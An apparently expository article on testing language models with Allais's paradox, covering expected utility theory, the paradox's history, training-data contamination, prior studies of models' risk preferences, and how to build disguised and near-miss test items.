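# Testing language models on the original Allais problems and on disguised versions

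## The two Allais problems and why a language model may know them

The Allais paradox is a pair of choice problems that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Each problem offers two lotteries with prizes in the millions, and many people make choices that together contradict expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about the paradox ever since, and students of decision theory learn about it early.

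Researchers now put such problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether the models have anything like stable preferences about risk or share human biases. Allais's problems seem well suited to this, since two short questions are enough to expose an inconsistency. But they are also among the most discussed questions in the field. Language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, and a model trained on discussions of Allais's problems may draw its answer from them rather than from any preference of its own.

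### The problems and the four ways to answer them

A lottery, in decision theory, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. A sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome. In the usual dollar version, Allais's problems look like this:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1A: $1 million for sure | 1B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
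| Problem 2 | 2A: 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 2B: 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

These are the original problems, from which experimenters have since built many variants. Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million French francs. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who answered him in 1954, used $500,000 and $2.5 million. The probabilities are the same in all three versions, and the larger prize is always five times the smaller.

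There are four possible pairs of answers to the two problems. Choosing 1A and 2A, or 1B and 2B, is consistent with expected utility theory. Choosing 1A and 2B, the Allais pattern, violates the theory, as does choosing 1B and 2A, the reverse pattern. Most people who violate the theory show the Allais pattern.

How many people do so depends on whom one asks and how. Philippe Mongin's 2018 historical study, *The Allais paradox*, collects the early figures. Allais polled colleagues and seminar members in 1952, and 46% of the answers he analysed violated the theory, though he published that number only in 1979. In five experiments between 1968 and 1979, the rate ranged from 27% to 61%, mostly in the lower part of that range. The 61% came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had chosen their amounts carefully. Later work has found the pattern fragile in human experiments.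 A 2010 blog post by a teacher of the subject, *the noble savage*, reports the Allais pattern for "over half" of Allais's respondents and about a third of the teacher's own students. "Over half" does not fit the 46%, which already covers violations of both kinds. The error is small, but language models learn what people usually answer partly from posts like this.

### An agent that only multiplies

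The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In millions of dollars:

- 1A: 1.00 × 1 = 1
- 1B: 0.10 × 5 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.39
- 2A: 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.11
- 2B: 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.50

An agent that only compares expected values picks 1B and 2B, each by a margin of $0.39 million. The margins are equal because the two options within each problem have the same outcome for 89 chances in 100 ($1 million in Problem 1, nothing in Problem 2). Those chances cancel out of the comparison, and the remaining 11 are identical across the two problems. The margins are also equal for other amounts and probabilities in the same structure, so such an agent never shows the Allais pattern or its reverse.

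This makes 1B with 2B a rather uninformative answer from a language model. A model that works out the expected values, which takes one line of arithmetic, and picks the larger each time will look perfectly consistent, but its answers won't show whether it has any attitude to risk beyond that calculation.

### Why no utility function fits the Allais pattern

Few people value money in strict proportion to its amount. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing each payoff with its worth to the chooser, its utility, before multiplying by the probability. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utility of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone takes 1A over 1B, the theory implies

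u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Now suppose the same person takes 2B over 2A. Then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This inequality is the opposite of the earlier one, so no three numbers satisfy both. The derivation assumed nothing about the shape of u, so caution about money alone does not explain the Allais pattern. A very cautious person can satisfy the theory by choosing 1A and 2A.

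Preferring 1A to 1B does take a lot of caution, though. With u(0) set to zero, 1A has the higher expected utility only if the first million is worth more than ten times as much as the next four million. Under logarithmic utility, a common textbook model of a cautious person, that holds only for someone who starts with about ten cents or less.

The contradiction comes from the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, not change which of the two is preferred. In symbols, for lotteries p, q and r and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r. Preferences can be represented by expected utility exactly when they satisfy this axiom, are complete and transitive, and meet a technical continuity condition.

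To see the axiom at work in Allais's problems, take an auxiliary lottery L that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Each option then splits into an 11% part and an 89% part:

- 1A: 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of $1 million
- 1B: 11% chance of L, 89% chance of $1 million
- 2A: 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing
- 2B: 11% chance of L, 89% chance of nothing

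Under the axiom, the 89% part is irrelevant, so both problems depend only on whether one prefers $1 million or L. Theorists call pairs built this way common-consequence problems, using "consequence" to mean an outcome.

The rewriting also assumes that an 11% chance of L is the same as a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Mongin points out that we cannot tell from experiments on the paradox whether people violate the independence axiom or this assumption. Most theorists blame the axiom, and he suspects they do so partly because it makes the mathematics of rival theories easier. Likewise, a language model that shows the Allais pattern has departed from expected utility, but the pattern alone does not show which assumption failed.

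### Allais thought the pattern was reasonable

Allais meant the paradox as an argument about rationality, though readers who meet it in a textbook tend to take it for an experimental finding. Mongin traces it to a conference on risk in Paris, from 12 to 17 May 1952, where nearly all the American participants, led by Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, defended expected utility. Their opponents were essentially Allais and two other Frenchmen, Massé and Morlat. The proceedings neither contain nor mention the paradox. Allais probably tried it on Savage in conversation outside the sessions, and Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. It was published the following year.

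Hardly anybody in Paris defended the theory as a description of real people. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose and defended it only as a norm. The dispute was about whether a rational person has to follow it, and in Mongin's reconstruction Allais argued in four steps:

1. Everyone agrees that real people do not follow expected utility.
2. No list of axioms settles whether a rational person should, because the same doubt applies to the axioms.
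3. A minimal definition of rationality is too weak to yield the theory. Allais's own had three parts: an orderly ranking of options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for lotteries that give better chances at every level of prize.
4. One can still look at how people of acknowledged good sense choose. Here Allais brought in his two problems, and held that very prudent people take 1A and 2B.

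Allais offered two reasons why people might choose 1A in Problem 1 but the bigger prize in Problem 2. The first is that 1A is certain, and a prudent person may well give up a chance at more for the certainty of a fortune. Problem 2 has no certain option, so this reason no longer applies and the person chooses the bigger prize. The second is that how people value one part of a lottery depends on the other parts. They see an 11% chance of a million differently if the remaining 89% also pays a million than if it pays nothing.

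That second reason rejects the independence axiom, and it is the real disagreement between the two camps. Samuelson defended the axiom by arguing that if the shared 89% comes up, the choice made no difference, and if it does not, one faces a choice between $1 million and L. Allais replied that this argument reasons from after the draw, whereas before the draw all the chances belong to one prospect, and a person may care how they combine.

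Savage answered in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he admitted that the Allais pattern had attracted him at first. He pictured each lottery as 100 numbered tickets. The B options lose on ticket 1 and pay their big prize on tickets 2 to 11, while tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B in each problem. He ignored those last 89 tickets, saw that the two problems then offered the same choice, and settled on 1A and 2A. He compared his first impulse to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to his order for a new car because the extra cost looks small, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

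The ticket argument is less decisive than it looks because, as Ole Hagen noted in 1972, Savage chose the layout himself. Moving the ten winning tickets of 2B to numbers 91 to 100 leaves every probability unchanged, but the two problems then no longer match ticket by ticket. Mongin concludes that Allais's two reasons are enough to reject the charge that the pattern is irrational, but not to show that people who obey expected utility are irrational.

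Little of this survived into the standard account. Mongin dates the change to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their rival model of how people choose, which treated the pattern purely as a fact about behaviour. Decision theorists now separate how people tend to choose from how they ought to choose, the distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) starts from. They treat the paradox as evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, with risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. A student therefore usually learns that people choose 1A and 2B along with the fact that doing so violates expected utility.

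### Contamination and recognition

A language model may have learned the same two things, since the material is easy to find. A graduate reader on formal epistemology, for example, reprints Savage's discussion as a chapter titled *Allais's Paradox*, and many lecture notes and blog posts cover the same material.

This problem is generally called contamination, and researchers define it in slightly different ways. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count any leaked information that "provides a signal for the correct label" of at least one test item. Their definition includes paraphrases of test items and copies with extra material around them. It generally excludes test questions without their answers, as well as skill at a type of task that a model learned from other examples.

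Allais's problems need a wider definition of contamination because they have no correct answer. They have a usual human answer and a theoretical verdict, and text about either could shape a model's choices. For a test like this, contamination is the presence of a test problem, or discussion of it, in a model's training data. General skill should still be exempt, because a model that applies expected utility theory to an unpublished lottery is using knowledge but isn't repeating a known answer.

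A model recognizes a problem when it identifies it as a known one, whether or not its answer mentions or uses that recognition. A model can have the Allais problems in its training data and still fail to connect them with a version about crop yields. It can also name the paradox in its first sentence and then make the same choice it would have made without recognizing the problem.

Contamination is fairly common on ordinary tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on exam questions in the published wording, in paraphrase and by indirect reference. Most models lost accuracy as the wording moved away from the original, with an average drop of 20 percentage points in law and ethics. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly dropped, but it had the highest rate of partial contamination in a separate probe in the same study, 76.6%, with no exact recall, so a model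 can be influenced by a test without being able to recite it.

Those questions had right answers, and contamination could only push scores up. With the Allais problems it can push either way.

A model that knows the Allais problems may reproduce the choices people are known to make. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on language models, sometimes naming the experiment in the instructions and sometimes presenting it as a routine task. The experiments did not include Allais's problems, but one tested the framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. When the experiment was not named, the model gpt-oss-120B took the sure option almost equally often under both descriptions, a gap of 2 percentage points. When it was named, the gap rose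 to 62 points, against roughly 50 in people. The gap was 79 points on an invented scenario, which rules out simple recall of the published figure. The model may have learned a general script for how such experiments come out, or it may have taken the name as an instruction. Naming an experiment does not always change the result. An experiment on sunk costs, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, produced no effect under any condition. The framing result also comes from one model and one pair of scenarios.

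A language model may copy a human behaviour even when told that it is a mistake. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They gave GPT-4o the abstract of a paper that presents loss aversion as a bias and puts the human weighting at 1.96 to 1. The model's choices then implied a weighting of 1.79, compared with 1.09 without the abstract. Qwen 2.5, the other model they tested, moved in the same direction but much less. They told the models to use only the information provided, which comes close to asking for imitation. In another experiment, which seems to lack that instruction, they gave the models an invented report of how people had bet. Both models leaned towards the reported behaviour, about as strongly for a sample of 43 people as for one of 10,583. These experiments all put the text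 in the prompt. It is plausible that text seen in training has the same effect, but this has not been shown.

A model may instead depart from the Allais pattern by giving the answers that expected utility theory recommends. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told models to think of themselves as rational investors who decide by expected utility, and then gave them standard questions from the psychology of choice. The answers became modestly more rational and less human-like. Adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases. These were older models, of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and the prompt gave them the rule. A model that recognises the Allais problems could recall the rule unprompted, along with the exact pairs of answers that satisfy it.

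A model's answers to the original problems can therefore have several origins. Choosing 1A and 2B fits a taste for certainty or a memory of what people usually choose. Choosing 1A and 2A fits extreme caution, but it is also the answer Savage published. Choosing 1B and 2B could come from indifference to risk, from multiplying payoffs by probabilities, or from remembering the lesson that the two choices ought to match. Repeating the original problems will not separate these explanations. That requires new problems with the same structure, to test whether a model's two choices still fit together, or still clash in Allais's direction, when it does not recognise the problem as Allais's.

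## How models answer the original problems

Allais's problems were probably in a language model's training data, but they are still a sensible starting point. The model's answers give a baseline for judging its answers to new problems, and they show whether there is any Allais pattern to explain. One might expect none, since models are trained on the textbooks and are good at arithmetic. The direct tests fit that expectation, but there are few of them and they used old models.

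### Taking the baseline

A prompt for Problem 1 can be very short:

> Choose one of two options. Option A: $1 million for sure. Option B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Which do you choose?

Problem 2 uses the same prompt format. The prompt should not name Allais, hint at a paradox or ask for a rational answer. Otherwise the wording should stay as close to the textbook as possible, because the baseline should show how a model answers the version it most likely knows. Small changes can affect people's answers too. People show the Allais pattern more readily when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when each lottery is a plain list of probabilities rather than a gamble in several stages, so shrinking the prizes or splitting the lotteries into stages would make it a different test.

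Each problem needs a fresh session, so that the model answers one without seeing the other. Seeing the two problems together nearly reveals the paradox, and a model can adjust its second answer to fit its first. For their two-part questions, Bini and colleagues instead put both parts into one request, told the model to treat them as completely separate, and counted each request as one participant. This copies experiments in which the same person answers both parts, and it yields pairs of answers. Fresh sessions yield only the share of safe choices in each problem, but they show what a model does when it can't check its answers for consistency.

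How much the presentation of a choice affects the answer depends on the model. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, and each of eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two options. For Claude Opus 5, this amount moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, and by almost 1 token depending on which option came first. Those are large shifts for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, neither change made any difference.

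The baseline should include both option orders, in case a model favours whichever option comes first. It should also include repeated samples, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Bini and colleagues collected 100 answers per question, and Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 per choice.

Reasoning is probably the most important setting. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on four axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, and found that models complied more often when they wrote out their thinking first. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. A baseline should test models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, as *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier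 one* did with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Several current models still reason somewhat at the lowest setting because users cannot turn reasoning off completely.

Two problems, two orders and two reasoning settings make eight conditions. At 100 answers per condition, each model needs 800 short answers, few enough that the test can be repeated whenever a new model comes out.

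Finally, the prompt should not have the model play a person or choose on someone's behalf. In the token gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.8 when it chose for a human whose preferences it had to estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 9.5 in both cases, which is as close to neutral as their method could show. Instructions about mood can have even larger effects and can easily override how the model would otherwise choose. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B stopped gambling almost entirely when instructed to be afraid.

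### Two direct tests on older models

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* (2023), the earliest of these tests, gave the Allais paradox to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has since replaced. The paper reports that the model violated the independence axiom, as many people do, but in the opposite direction, which on the original problems means choosing 1B and 2A.

This result is strange because a model would not produce it by recalling the usual human answers, recalling the theory's answers, or doing the arithmetic. The reverse pattern could reflect an odd attitude to risk, or sensitivity to the prompt or the order of the options. Either way, it is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

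*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* tested GPT-4 on two variants of the Allais paradox, a common-consequence problem and a common-ratio problem, and GPT-4 avoided the paradox in both. A common-ratio problem starts with a choice between, say, a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, then divides both chances of winning by the same number. Under expected utility theory, this should not change anyone's preference, but many people switch to the larger prize.

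GPT-4 failed on the Ellsberg paradox, which is about unknown probabilities. In one version, an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or black. No single estimate of the unknown mix can justify both preferences. When the prompt included some general principles of rational choice, it passed this test as well.

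The Ellsberg paradox is also a textbook classic, so if GPT-4 had passed the Allais problems just by recalling what textbooks recommend, one would expect it to pass Ellsberg's as well. Calculation explains the difference better. Allais's problems state every probability, and a simple expected-value calculation favours 1B and 2B by a wide margin. Ellsberg's unknown urn has no stated probabilities, and if one assumes that both colours are equally likely, the two urns have the same expected value. Models tend to choose the safer option in ties. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most took the sure option when a gamble had the same expected value. A model that calculates first and chooses the safer option when the calculation doesn't settle the choice would pass Allais's problems and fail Ellsberg's.

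That is a guess about the mechanism, though, based on one model's results. Memorization could produce the same split if GPT-4 had learned the theory's answer for Allais and the usual human answer for Ellsberg.

### Models do show other famous biases

The larger study by Bini and colleagues is not a better test of whether models avoid the Allais pattern, because it includes no common-consequence problem. It tests twelve models on sixteen well-known questions, six of them about preferences. Those six cover diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses, loss aversion, probability weighting, narrow framing, ambiguity aversion and hyperbolic discounting, the last of which is about time and not risk. Two of the questions come from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, but the study does not use that paper's well-known variant of Allais's problems.

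Models of the GPT-4 generation did not generally avoid famous biases. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer on four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on five. Across the four model families, newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give the human answer to a preference question. The effect of size is less clear. Large models were about 32 points less likely than small ones of the same generation to give the answer that expected utility theory recommends, but the 21-point rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The remaining answers were neither human-like nor what the theory recommends.

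The question on diminishing sensitivity has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and then gambled on the loss, and they did so in all 100 answers. Llama 3 70B made equivalent choices in both parts all 100 times.

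The sure option and the gamble have the same expected value in this question. The options in Ellsberg's question on ambiguity aversion also have equal expected values if one treats the unknown colours as equally likely, and all four models gave the human answer to it every time. Perhaps models give human-like answers mainly when expected value does not favour either option. If so, one should not expect such answers in Allais's problems, where the expected values are far apart.

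The question on loss aversion does not fit this account. It offers an even chance of winning slightly more than one could lose, so accepting has the higher expected value. GPT-4 accepted every time, but Claude 3 Opus refused, as people typically do, in 66 of 100 cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused in 88. These models could surely have worked out the expected value. GPT-4's success therefore does not show that other models of its generation avoided the Allais pattern as well.

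### Digital twins answer for somebody else

Some researchers instead use an Allais problem to test whether a model can stand in for a human respondent. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of people's answers to a long survey and a set of classic decision problems, including Allais's. A digital twin is a model that is given one person's earlier answers in its prompt and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

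Across 17 tasks, the twins' accuracy was between 68% and 72%, depending on the model. A twin can reach this accuracy by predicting what most people say. A harder test is to correlate people's answers with their twins' answers, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people. Most of these correlations were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers. Of the 16 biases in the human sample, the twins reproduced 5 with Gemma-4-31B-it and 11 with DeepSeek V4-Flash, the best of the six models.

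A twin's choice in an Allais problem is therefore hard to interpret as the model's own preference. If the twin takes the sure million, the model may have inferred from the survey that this person is cautious. If it takes the gamble and the person did not, the model may have predicted the person's choice wrongly. The model's task is to predict what somebody else would choose, and it could do this perfectly while having quite different dispositions of its own, or none.

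The errors often lean towards the correct or calculated answer. One task measures anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, by asking how many countries there are in Africa. The twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases, although many of the people they were imitating presumably did not know it. In another task, the best strategy is to predict the more likely outcome every time, which every model did, compared with only 30% of people. So recall and calculation can override an instruction to imitate a person, and this may also be what happens when a twin avoids the Allais pattern but its human did not.

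### Recall, calculation and preference

The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from simpler gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are more stable and closer to risk-neutral than older ones. They suspect both changes occurred because models increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the higher one. Older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt let them reason before answering or showed all the choices together, both of which make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, a model could choose 1B and 2B under all eight baseline conditions by running the same calculation each time, without having a settled attitude to risk.

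Always choosing the higher expected value can fairly be described as a risk-neutral preference, but then the size of the prizes should make no difference, and for the leading models it does. In gambles with an expected value of $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was about 8% below the expected value, and Claude Sonnet 5's was about 24% below. Choosing 1A over 1B means giving up 28% of the expected value, so these figures suggest that both models would choose 1B, though only by a small margin for Sonnet 5. They are weak evidence about Allais's problems, however, because the worse outcome in those gambles still paid half the expected value, whereas 1B carries a 1% chance of nothing. A model that is especially averse to ending up with nothing could still choose 1A.

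Comparing answers with reasoning on and off helps a little. If a model picks 1B and 2B with reasoning on and something else with it off, the written calculation probably changed its answers, although reasoning could also have given the model time to recognise the problem and recall the theory's answer. If the answers stay the same, the model may have a stable preference, or it may have remembered a consistent pair of answers or done the arithmetic without writing it down.

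## Writing new problems with the same structure

To separate recall, calculation and preference, a test needs problems that are new to the model. This is more pressing for newer models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests of bias. This could be because they reason better or because they have memorized the tests.

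New versions of Allais's problems are easy to write because the originals are one case of a general form. But almost any change that hides the original from a model can also change how people answer.

### The general form

The form has four adjustable numbers: a prize M, a larger prize H, a probability p and a smaller probability q.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | M for sure | H with probability q, M with probability 1 − p, nothing with probability p − q |
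| Problem 2 | M with probability p, otherwise nothing | H with probability q, otherwise nothing |

Setting p = 0.11, q = 0.10, M = $1 million and H = $5 million gives Allais's original problems. Option 1B then pays $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01. In Problem 2, one option pays $1 million with probability 0.11 and the other pays $5 million with probability 0.10.

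Other values work just as well. The two options in each problem still share an outcome for 1 − p of the probability: M in Problem 1 and nothing in Problem 2. Subtracting the expected utility of B from that of A leaves the same expression in both problems:

p u(M) − q u(H) − (p − q) u(0).

If this is positive, expected utility theory requires choosing A in both problems, and if it is negative, B in both. The theory therefore requires the two choices in every new item to match, whatever the utility function.

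Three quantities define an item, apart from the absolute size of its prizes. The first is p, the probability that the choice makes any difference. The second is q/p, the chance that option B wins when the choice makes a difference, which is 10/11, or about 91%, in the original. The third is M/H, which measures how close the two prizes are and which Allais set at one fifth.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) built new items from this form. One pair of problems uses p = 0.25 and q = 0.20, and another uses p = 0.50 and q = 0.25. They tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could predict individual people's choices, so their results provide little evidence about what the models would choose for themselves, but their method of writing items can be used directly here.

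### Four kinds of disguise

The mildest disguise changes the sentences, labels and currency but keeps the probabilities. This barely changes the decision, and it replaces the exact text that a model may have memorised. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known puzzles, on lookalikes that needed a different solution, and on those lookalikes in a new context. All the models did better on the lookalikes in the new context, which suggests that the familiar wording had led them to recall the wrong solution. But a reworded Allais problem still puts an 89% chance and a 1% chance next to a sure fortune, and those numbers are probably almost as recognisable as the problem's name.

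New values of p and q remove that signature. Changing only the prizes does not, since experimenters have used many different prizes with Allais's probabilities. But the new values may also remove the effect. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) sorted 81 earlier experiments on people by their probabilities. They compared the Allais shift, which is how much more often people chose the safer option in Problem 1 than in Problem 2. The shift equals the share of people who show the Allais pattern minus the share who show the reverse pattern. It averaged 17.4 percentage points at Allais's own probabilities and −3.05 at all others, where the reverse pattern was slightly more common.

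Prizes could explain part of that gap, because experimenters who used Allais's probabilities often also used his prizes of millions. But McGranaghan and colleagues also found a gap in their own experiment, which had 2,102 people, 20 combinations of probabilities and prizes below $60. The shift was 7.9 points close to Allais's probabilities and −6.5 points elsewhere. The ratio q/p mattered most. Lowering it by 0.1 reduced the shift by about 5 points, both in their data and in the earlier experiments.

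A stronger disguise replaces money with trees, working hours or doses of a medicine. The problem then no longer looks like a lottery question, a type that a model may associate with Allais even when every number is new. Changing the setting also makes it easy to write many items. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a dataset of bias tests built from templates, each stating a general decision with gaps for the details of a setting. For the certainty effect, the extra pull of a sure outcome, the study used hand-written numerical problems and matched controls without the element that triggers the bias. A new setting can, however, bring in values and background knowledge that the numbers do not express. A model may treat 60 trees as too many for a park, or a 4% failure rate as implausible for a medicine.

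The remaining disguise keeps the probabilities but displays them differently, for instance as counts out of 100 or as a gamble in several stages. This may alter the decision more than any of the other changes. In *Three Variants on the Allais Example* (1989), Conlisk found that two small changes greatly reduced the Allais pattern among students. One presented the choice in three steps, and the other shifted the lotteries so that none was certain. Removing certainty can therefore also affect the decision, and Ellis and Huang did this in half of their Allais-type items by giving the safe option a 95% chance of paying.

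A staged display can separate the shared 89% chance from the rest. The chooser then no longer has to work out that the two problems have a common part, which is a step in Savage's reasoning, so the test measures less. Savage's own table of 100 numbered tickets is a particularly bad choice because it reveals the structure and a model may well know it from textbooks.

These changes are best made one at a time. If a model shows the Allais pattern on the original problems but not on a version about trees with new numbers and a staged display, any of the three changes could be responsible. A series of items, each differing from the previous one in a single respect, shows where the answers change. Bose calls the difference between a model's results on familiar and on new content the domain gap, and such a series splits that gap into the parts that arise at each step.

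### A variant with tied expected values

A model that only multiplies answers the original problems consistently. To take that route away, one can choose prizes that make the expected values equal. This happens whenever M/H equals q/p. Take p = 0.24, q = 0.20, M = $50 and H = $60, which makes both ratios 5/6:

- 1A: 1.00 × 50 = 50
- 1B: 0.20 × 60 + 0.76 × 50 + 0.04 × 0 = 50
- 2A: 0.24 × 50 + 0.76 × 0 = 12
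- 2B: 0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 0 = 12

Multiplying each prize by its probability now gives a tie in both problems, so the model's choice must depend on something else. The Allais pattern could arise if certainty favours 1A in Problem 1, while in Problem 2 the larger prize favours 2B because chances of 24% and 20% look much alike. Under expected utility theory, by contrast, anyone even slightly risk-averse takes 1A and 2A, and anyone who likes risk takes 1B and 2B. The tied variant is therefore a far more sensitive test of mild caution than the original problems.

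A model can still use a shortcut when the numbers are equal. If it always picks the first option, it will look consistent, which is one reason to test both orders. It may instead choose the safer option, as most models did in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*.

Small changes to H can reveal this habit. At H = $62, option B's expected value is $0.40 higher than A's in both problems, and at H = $58 it is $0.40 lower. A model that chooses the safer option only in exact ties will switch to B in both problems as soon as H exceeds $60. A more cautious model will switch at a higher H, which will be the same in both problems if the model obeys the independence axiom.

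McGranaghan and colleagues measured people's switching points this way. Their combination closest to the tied variant has p = 0.20, q = 0.16 and M = $24, so the expected values tie at H = $30. On average, people required an H of $36.36 to give up the safer option in Problem 1 and $36.46 in Problem 2, practically no difference. At p = 0.30 and q = 0.24, the averages were $39.37 and $36.44, a small difference in Allais's direction. Ellis and Huang expected no common-consequence effect from their pair with p = 0.25 and q = 0.20.

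Most people would probably choose 1A and 2A in the tied variant. If a model shows a strong Allais pattern here, it is unlikely to be reproducing how people choose with such numbers. It may have its own bias toward certainty, or it may be applying the textbook account to a problem where it does not hold.

A companion item with p = 0.50, q = 0.15, M = $30 and H = $100 can sharpen this contrast. The expected values tie again, at $30 in Problem 1 and $15 in Problem 2. With these probabilities and M at $9, people in McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment wanted a prize of about $30 before they would gamble in Problem 1, but $38 in Problem 2. They were more willing to gamble when the alternative was certain, which is the opposite of what Allais's example suggests. A model that has learned only that people take the sure thing in Problem 1 and gamble in Problem 2 would predict the reverse of how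 people behave on this item.

The same tied numbers also fit a setting without money. Problem 1 could read:

> A town can join one of two tree-planting schemes for its park. Scheme A provides 50 trees for sure. Scheme B has a 20% chance of providing 60 trees, a 76% chance of 50 trees and a 4% chance of no trees. Which scheme do you choose?

In Problem 2, Scheme A has a 24% chance of providing 50 trees, and Scheme B has a 20% chance of providing 60. Under either scheme, the park otherwise gets none.

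To check that the utilities still line up, set the utility of no trees at zero. Scheme A is then better in Problem 1 if

u(50) > 0.20 u(60) + 0.76 u(50),

which simplifies to 0.24 u(50) > 0.20 u(60). In Problem 2 that is already the comparison. Either way, A is better exactly when 50 trees are worth more than five sixths as much as 60. The value of a tree need not be constant for this to work. It only has to be the same in both problems.

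Some stories make one option obviously better in both problems, so consistent answers to them are uninformative. If the park has room for only 50 trees, the extra ten are worthless and A is better in both problems. B is better in both if the park needs 60 trees to complete an avenue and has no use for fewer. The prompt should therefore make clear that the park can use every tree and that even a few would be useful.

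Other stories break the structure by making the same outcome worse in one problem than in the other. If getting no trees means in Problem 1 that the scheme collapsed and the park lost its funding, but in Problem 2 only that an application failed, a chooser can take 1A and 2B without violating the theory. Blame can have the same effect, since a manager who turned down 50 certain trees and ended up with none has more to explain than one who lost a long shot. The prompt should rule out such side effects as far as possible. Because the park story adds a beneficiary, which changed one model's answers in Mikaelson and colleagues' token gambles, it makes sense to also run a money version with the same numbers.

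### Near-miss controls

Disguised variants keep the structure of the original problem but change its appearance. A near-miss control looks like the original, but its structure is changed so that the textbook lesson no longer applies.

The simplest change raises the 10% chance in 2B to 12% and leaves everything else alone. Problem 2 is now a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 12% chance of $5 million, so 2B is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. A very cautious person may still prefer 1A in Problem 1. For example, suppose u(0) = 0, u(1) = 0.95 and u(5) = 1, with prizes in millions of dollars. Leaving out the 89% chance of $1 million that both options in Problem 1 share, 1A gives 0.11 × 0.95 = 0.1045 and 1B gives 0.10, so 1A is better. In Problem 2, 2A gives 0.1045 and 2B gives 0.12, so 2B is better.

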